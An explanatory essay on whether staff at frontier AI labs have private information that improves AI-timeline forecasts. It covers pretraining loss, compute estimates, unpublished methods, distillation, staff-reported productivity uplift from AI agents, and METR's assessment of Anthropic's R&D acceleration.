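The ECI did not bend sharply upwards in early 2026, though it should have if a lower loss led directly to greater ability. Neither did the MCI, another capabilities index. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

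Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately. A benchmark score can also depend on how much the model gains from writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. If a new model were far better at immediate prediction but gained less from long reasoning than earlier models did, its loss would fall well below the earlier loss trend while its benchmark score stayed close to the earlier benchmark trend.

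In April 2024, by contrast, growth in the best ECI score sped up by an estimated 90 percent, according to Epoch AI, around the time reasoning models began to appear. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period, so an insider who watched only the loss would have missed the acceleration.

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage. To show how much this can matter, he compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

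| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

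Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, and later training as letting the model access it. A pretrained model may have seen every method needed to solve a hard problem but still rarely combine them correctly. Through reinforcement learning, it learns to work in steps, check its results and try again. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this, because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

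According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. A low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a strong model, so a sharp fall in loss can reasonably support a short timeline. A flat curve gives little support for a long timeline, because a model with mediocre loss may still be strong.

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it as the basis for a limit on AI development. He warns that a lab could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by adjusting the final phase of pretraining. If labs adopted such limits, outsiders would have to treat published losses with more suspicion, while staff would still know the real results.

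### How far ahead the experiments reach

Insiders are probably less than a year ahead of the public in predicting any single model. If GPT-4's training run took three or four months, as outsiders estimate for large runs, OpenAI's staff knew its approximate loss ten or eleven months before the public could use it. Labs now release most models sooner after training, so half a year may be more typical. In August 2026, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. But its AECI score was 175.8, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so models with nearly the same loss can still differ in ability.

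A scaling curve fitted to this year's training method may be out of date by next year. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which would take more than six years if a lab's largest run grew fourfold every year. To forecast that far ahead, the lab would need to know how much compute it will have and keep training models in the same way. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been so rapid that it now accounts for most of the growth in ability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

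A change of method can also give insiders their greatest advantage. An outsider who extended OpenAI's earlier trend from February to November 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02. On METR's fitted line, it fell by about 0.12. If gw is right about the backlog, OpenAI researchers who had tested the saved-up improvements on small models could have predicted much of this drop. Outsiders could have guessed that OpenAI would eventually fix its pretraining, but they could not have known how much it would gain.

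Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The unreleased model's loss was 0.732 in November 2026, and when models reach that range depends almost entirely on which rate of progress continues.

| Annual fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, METR's rate since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.04, the average since GPT-4 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
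| 0.022, METR's rate before February 2026 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

An OpenAI employee who has recent scaling results and the schedule for the next run may have a good idea which row is closest, which helps with forecasting because the dates differ by up to two years. But the employee would still not know what a model with a loss of 0.68 could do. According to 杨, Pachocki says that researchers do not yet have tests for some of the abilities that may appear. Nobody has published a loss at which a model becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and the lab cannot find one by testing its small models if none of them has that ability.

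## Compute plans and unpublished research methods

How fast a lab's models improve depends on how much computing power it has and how well the lab uses it. Outsiders can estimate the amount fairly closely, because data centres are hard to hide and many of the companies that supply them publish accounts. They know less about how a lab divides its compute between uses, and even less about its unpublished training methods.

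### Counting a lab's chips from outside

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch used Nvidia's sales to estimate which chips OpenAI had added each year, then divided the power by what each type of chip consumes. It allowed for rounding, for delays between sale and installation, and for a 10 percent chance that the power figures included cooling. As a check, Epoch repeated the estimate using OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024,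 at 384,000 and 506,000.

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow from the bottom of Epoch AI's estimated range to the top in about five months. An employee who knows the exact number of chips therefore has an advantage over Epoch AI of at most a few months of growth.

Estimates for other labs are weaker. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how much of its fleet DeepMind gets. The figure for Anthropic, 1.19 million, relies mainly on a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, and Anthropic's finance staff presumably know the reason.

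Anthropic has since had to disclose more to sell shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in its November filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over about two decades. Not all compute contracts are binding for their full term. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so only about three months of payments are guaranteed in a deal worth over $40 billion.

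Long-range plans also reach the public. OpenAI told investors that it expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. That requires its power use to grow only about 1.7-fold a year. If its power use kept tripling every year, it would pass 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Newer chips do more with each watt, so compute will grow faster than power, but the plan still implies that compute will grow more slowly later in the decade. This is a reason for a longer timeline if progress depends mainly on compute.

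### What stays private about compute

Data center plans often slip. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could arrive late. By October, at least 47 large American projects had stalled, collapsed or failed to win approval that year, according to a Financial Times count cited in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026).

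Outsiders notice some of these problems early. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reports that industry analysts warned in July that gas shortages could delay a 2.45-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI by a year or two. But suppliers tell their partners first. 정 reports that in September Oracle warned the companies involved in a New Mexico data centre that its power might come late, but kept the official opening date, so those companies had a reason to doubt the date that was not in the public schedule.

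Insiders can also misjudge how much compute they will need. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It probably wouldn't have paid the higher price if its planners had foreseen the demand.

It is harder to see how a lab uses its chips than how many it has. A lab needs them to serve customers, run experiments and train the models it releases. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between customers and research. It calculated that final training runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax. Company accounts don't settle how labs divide their compute. Anthropic reported $9.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter, but the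 investment research site Sacra notes that the figure covers more than serving customers.

How a lab divides its compute can matter more than how many chips it has. Suppose an outsider knows that OpenAI has exactly 1.74 million H100 equivalents, but knows only that research gets 40 to 60 percent of them and that final training runs get 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the research share. Final training would then use an average of between 67,000 and 236,000 H100 equivalents over a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, growing from the low figure to the high one takes 11 months, about twice the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip count when that is also measured in months of growth.

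A lab can also concentrate its training compute in one large run or spread it over several smaller ones. SpaceX disclosed in its filing that Grok 5 was training at its Colossus II data centre, which limits how large the run could be. Staff with access to the schedule also know how much of the site the run was using and when it would finish, which the filing did not include.

Failed runs are even harder to detect. If a lab buys many more chips and releases nothing better, an outsider can't easily tell whether a run went wrong, the chips went to serving customers, or the lab is keeping a strong model to itself. Sometimes the news leaks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), for example, mentions reports that Meta had discussed abandoning its Llama 4 Behemoth model. The cause of a failure also matters, because a software bug might delay progress by a few months, whereas a training method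 that has stopped working could delay it by years.

### What past secrets would have told a forecaster

Buck lists three discoveries about training that people inside labs knew about before the public did. These discoveries would have changed a forecast in quite different ways.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google's DeepMind published them in 2022. Training compute is roughly six times the product of a model's parameters and its training tokens, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind showed that labs had been making their models too large for the compute they used. It trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and Chinchilla performed better.

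A forecaster who learned this early should have expected better models soon at no extra cost. But the discovery also meant labs would run short of text sooner. A lab with 100 times the compute needed about three times as much text under the older scaling advice, but ten times as much under the new rule. The secret was therefore evidence for faster progress over the next year or two, and perhaps for slower progress later.

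Knowing about OpenAI's work on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, would have been more useful. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could make this reasoning much better, which gave labs a way to improve models without a larger pretraining run. An outsider who knew this in late 2023 would have had strong reason to expect the following year's reasoning models. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it, so OpenAI may not have realised how much of an advantage it had.

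The release of o1 showed that the method worked, but not how far labs could take it. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of compute spending. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a lab's training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. If the lab raises the share to 50 percent within a year, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. The next year, with the share unchanged, it grows only fourfold. Staff know how much further their lab can raise the share, but outsiders have to guess. No slowdown was obvious by September 2026, when Amodei wrote that progress had sped up, but other advances could have hidden one.

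The remaining secret on Buck's list was that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks, the kind AI agents do, would not produce the enormous gains many people expected. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew this well before outsiders did, but he doesn't cite an experiment, so this is only his impression. He names a published scenario of rapid AI progress that depended partly on such gains, and its readers would have made better forecasts if they had known.

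Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that more reinforcement learning will be enough. She gives a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher within three years if it is, and 20 percent if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 40 percent. An insider who starts with the same beliefs and sees the experiments fail should lower that estimate to 20 percent.

Bad news of this kind may also stay private longer than good news. A successful method eventually appears in a product that rivals can study, but a failed one produces nothing to release, and the lab has little reason to tell competitors or investors about it. Outsiders guessing what the labs are hiding should therefore consider abandoned projects as well as breakthroughs.

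### Whether the labs still have many secrets

Buck's main evidence that labs now have few important secrets is that open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap for the first five months of 2026 at 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October.

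Methods spread when researchers gossip or change employers, and when a public release shows rivals that an approach is worth trying. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 needed, though the figure for o1 is speculative. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one lab finds an important advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

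However, rivals can also copy a model's abilities without knowing its developers' methods, by training on its outputs (distillation). Epoch AI describes small models trained this way on R1's outputs. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, but only 34 percent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72. Judged on mathematics alone, the small model would have seemed nearly as good as R1.

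Distilling competitors' models may be common. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but calls the evidence patchy. With compute growing fourfold a year, a threefold saving equals more than nine months of growth. A developer whose models trail by four months could therefore be about a year behind if it couldn't distil Claude or GPT.

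But distillation probably can't fully explain how these companies stay within months of the frontier. Some have about a tenth of a frontier lab's compute, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone could make up the difference. They probably also need good training methods, whether their own or copied. This supports Buck's view that labs hold few important secrets, although he too thinks the lag in scores understates how far behind the rivals' methods are.

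His list of past secrets is weaker evidence because it can include only secrets that came out, and an insider might know of a fourth that never did. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so rivals would find it much harder to keep up if labs started reserving their best models for their own staff.

### How far ahead this knowledge reaches

Knowledge of the next training run is useful for about a year. Staff know the run's planned size before it begins, a large run takes three or four months, and testing and release can take several more. Staff can also learn early if the run fails.

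Construction plans extend further into the future, but give insiders less of an advantage. Companies often announce large sites a year or more before they open, and Anthropic has said publicly that it will spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Insiders' main advantage is knowing which opening dates are likely to slip. A year's delay at a large site could considerably change a forecast for 2027 or 2028, but would hardly affect one for 2045.

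Knowledge of unpublished methods probably helps with forecasting for one to two years. When an idea works on small models, the lab has to test it at larger scale before using it in a major training run. o1 took at least ten months to go from an early result to a product. Rivals then need time to discover what changed. Even if they understand the method at once, Epoch AI assumes they need about three months for a new training run. Both stages could get shorter if AI speeds up research.

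Someone who has seen a lab's compute schedule and its best unpublished results may have good grounds to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 instead of 2029. A forecast for 2035 depends mostly on untested ideas and on data centres that nobody has started to build. Insiders may still judge better than outsiders whether new ideas will keep coming, but they would be relying more on their research experience than on private information.

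## What lab researchers report about AI speeding up their own work

Many researchers at frontier labs now spend much of the day directing AI agents that write code and run experiments. They would probably be the first to notice if each model had begun to speed up work on the next, which would strongly support a short timeline. But a large speedup in one part of research can make little difference to the overall pace, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

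### From faster coding to faster progress

To improve a model, a researcher thinks of a change, writes code to test it, waits while the experiment runs on the lab's chips, and decides what the result means. If an AI agent writes the code in minutes, the experiment can start sooner. Running more experiments each month should lead to more discoveries, provided the lab has enough chips to run them and the researcher has enough ideas worth testing.

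The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose AI makes 60 percent of a researcher's work five times faster and doesn't change the other 40 percent. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 52 (40 + 12), a speedup of about 1.9 times. If AI did the 60 percent instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, a speedup of 2.5 times.

A lab's research also depends on computing power, which does not increase when staff work faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It suggests that a lab's research speeds up by the speedup of its staff to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in its compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if compute stays the same, staff who work 1.9 times as fast make the lab's research only 1.4 times as fast. They would have to work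 3.5 times as fast to double its speed.

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, can therefore be 5 for coding, 1.9 for the researcher and 1.4 for the lab at the same time. A timeline depends mostly on the lab's uplift, but staff usually report the figure for coding or for the researcher.

### What the labs have measured

The best-known staff estimate comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have on the same kinds of projects without any AI model. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

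Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff, without AI, could do four hours of work every hour without tiring. The author would radically shorten his timelines if he believed AI had produced such a gain, but he found it unclear whether Anthropic meant this.

Anthropic's estimate for the whole company was much lower. It wrote in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still did not think its research was moving twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula implies that a fourfold uplift across all research work would have made the lab 2.1 times as fast. If the formula is roughly right, the staff overestimated their gains or were thinking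 of only part of their work.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic reported in its October share filing that the figure for September was above 90 percent. Compared with 2024, code per engineer per day was eight times as high in the second quarter and more than 45 times as high in the third, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 金融界.

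Anthropic did this counting itself, and US regulators do not check the accuracy of a share filing before investors read it. The company also had a reason to emphasise these numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that automating AI research was the core of the company's business plan.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, total output has risen tenfold if engineers still write as much by hand as they used to, but has not risen at all if they write only a tenth as much. Redwood Research had earlier published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates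 the productivity gain.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI played some part in over 90 percent of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's own models judged whether Claude led the work, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI raters can review far more work than people could, but if they are too generous in deciding that Claude "led" a task, every month's figure will be too high. That would not easily explain the rise since February, unless the raters also became more generous.

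Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and showed various models the work up to that point. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggested next step with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. The results suggest that AI is improving at some of the work that limits the speedup in the 100-hour example. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

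OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a similar pattern, with researchers writing code faster and running more experiments. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected a smaller speedup in overall progress than in these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

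### How badly people can misjudge the help they get

The clearest reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work came from a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial included 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid its use. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

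The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent saving, and machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 38 percent.

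Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They understood their own work and were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

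The trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it is saving them time. It doesn't show that agents slow down researchers at Anthropic in 2026, because the models were much weaker than today's and the developers knew their large, complicated projects unusually well.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks and the new developers took 4 percent less. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

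Some developers refused to take part, which was easier to do because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long any single task had taken.

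Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI cuts three of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 24 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving. A lab running the same experiment on its own researchers would probably have even more trouble, because they rely on agents more heavily and an hour of their time costs more.

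METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, in which an AI model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but only on tasks the staff had chosen to give Claude.

In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI can greatly speed up tasks of little value. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it before.

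Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

The survey also suggests that much of what lab staff experience isn't private. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and their threefold speedup is not far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported with a newer model. Outside programmers who use the latest public agents all day have had a similar experience a few months after lab staff.

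### A survey that may have erred the other way

Staff can also have reasons to play down what AI can do. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

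METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the survey's sample was small and that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also told staff that it would use the survey to help decide whether a higher risk level applied, and had put the question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both could have encouraged answers that made the model look weaker.

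Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted them, but not those whose answers were reassuring, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The survey showed only that the other 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up.

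METR did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough, but it still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of people using the model without any credible report of such automation.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa thinks the eightfold rise in code is strong evidence of a large speedup, even if we ignore people's impressions. His simplest model treats research output as the product of coding and other work, each raised to the share of time it took before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and now produce eight times as much code but no more of anything else, their output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

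The formula from the 100-hour example gives a lower answer. If half the work becomes eight times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.8. That formula assumes every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, in which case researchers would finish 1.8 times as many projects and write only 1.8 times as much code. But Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much, so either much of the extra code isn't very useful, or it can partly replace other work. For instance, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run.

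Kwa tried different assumptions about the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily code can replace other work. The table's last column applies his equations to the third-quarter figure, which Anthropic disclosed after he wrote his analysis.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Researcher uplift at 8 times the code | Researcher uplift at 45 times the code |
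|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 times | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 (Kwa's simplest model) | 8 times | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 2.91 | 12.2 |

At eight times the code, the estimate hardly depends on how well code replaces other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers will produce that much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If it replaces other work well, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller coding speedup is enough. Kwa points out that the two cases agree only by mathematical coincidence, for increases of around 7.4 times. At 45 times, the estimates range from 3.7 to 12.2, so the newer, larger figure is less useful to a forecaster.

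Kwa worries most that the new code may be worth less per line. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, and AI helps more with routine code than with important code, his estimate falls to about 2. He also says researchers may write code that adds little to their research because coding with AI is fun. His central estimate for researcher uplift is still about 2.5.

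Nate Rush, a colleague at METR who helped run the first trial, agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one measure. Rush estimates that Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code, if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Kwa's simplest model would then give an uplift of 1.6.

Even Kwa's figure of 2.5 is compatible with Anthropic's more modest view of the company as a whole, because Greenblatt's formula converts it to a speedup of about 1.7 for the lab, with compute unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's autumn study of Anthropic's private data found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

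### From a working day to a forecast

Researchers can tell without a survey that they have stopped writing code by hand, or that an agent fixed in two hours what used to take days. They also see failures that don't appear in company blog posts. Their experience is very good evidence about whether AI can do a particular kind of research task, and with an unreleased model it may be the only evidence.

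Researchers have much less evidence when they estimate the speedup. Nobody repeats a month's work without AI, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken. Finishing her own experiments faster doesn't tell a researcher whether the whole lab is progressing faster, since her colleagues may be waiting for the same chips. She also may not know whether AI will soon be able to choose research problems well, which Anthropic still regards as a human strength.

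These uncertainties considerably affect timelines. Lifland and colleagues forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive by assuming that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or until May 2028. Starting instead from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported would move the date to about September 2027, while starting from 1.2, near the top of what METR's second trial measured, would move it to about May 2029.

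Kokotajlo assumes that the staff exaggerate, but he thinks the trend in their answers is still informative. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over 1 doubled more than three times. If they exaggerated the gain by the same proportion each time, the doubling time would be the same. He still chose a slower rate, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date and partly because other researchers he respects think the gain is growing more slowly. The mix of people answering may also have changed. Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, compared with 130 in the Mythos poll, so a forecaster would learn more from asking the same researchers the same question every few months.

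## What an outside evaluator found in Anthropic's private data

Lab researchers can describe how much faster they work, but few can tell how much faster their whole company is improving its models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to find out. METR calls this a high-access assessment, in which an outside evaluator sees a lab's non-public data and publishes its conclusions after the lab has removed confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a test of how informative private data is, because outsiders studied the data.

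### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models too, Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR also learned when models became available to most employees, so it could put private and public models on the same timeline.

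METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so an engineer who used them every day would have known more about how they behaved. But METR probably saw a wider range of records than most engineers do. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of these records, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, and forecasts for a future model.

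METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

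METR controlled its own methods and findings, but Anthropic decided which records METR could use and could refuse individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

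The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any speedup. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

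The choice substantially changes a forecast. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new AECI trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If an ability needs a model 20 points better than today's best, reaching it would take about 16 months at the earlier rate, 11 months at 1.4 times that rate, and eight months at 1.9 times.

METR combined the scores with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear goals and answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate may not apply to more complex work. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, with models scoring near full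 marks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent, but that other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw early signs that it might soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

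### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still say so and list the topics of the redacted material, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are also missing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not read the unredacted version.

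Outsiders can therefore see some evidence that Anthropic sped up, but little evidence of why. As with OpenAI's falling loss, the cause matters for timelines, because a speedup that comes from AI should lead to further speedups, while one that comes from a better training method may not last.

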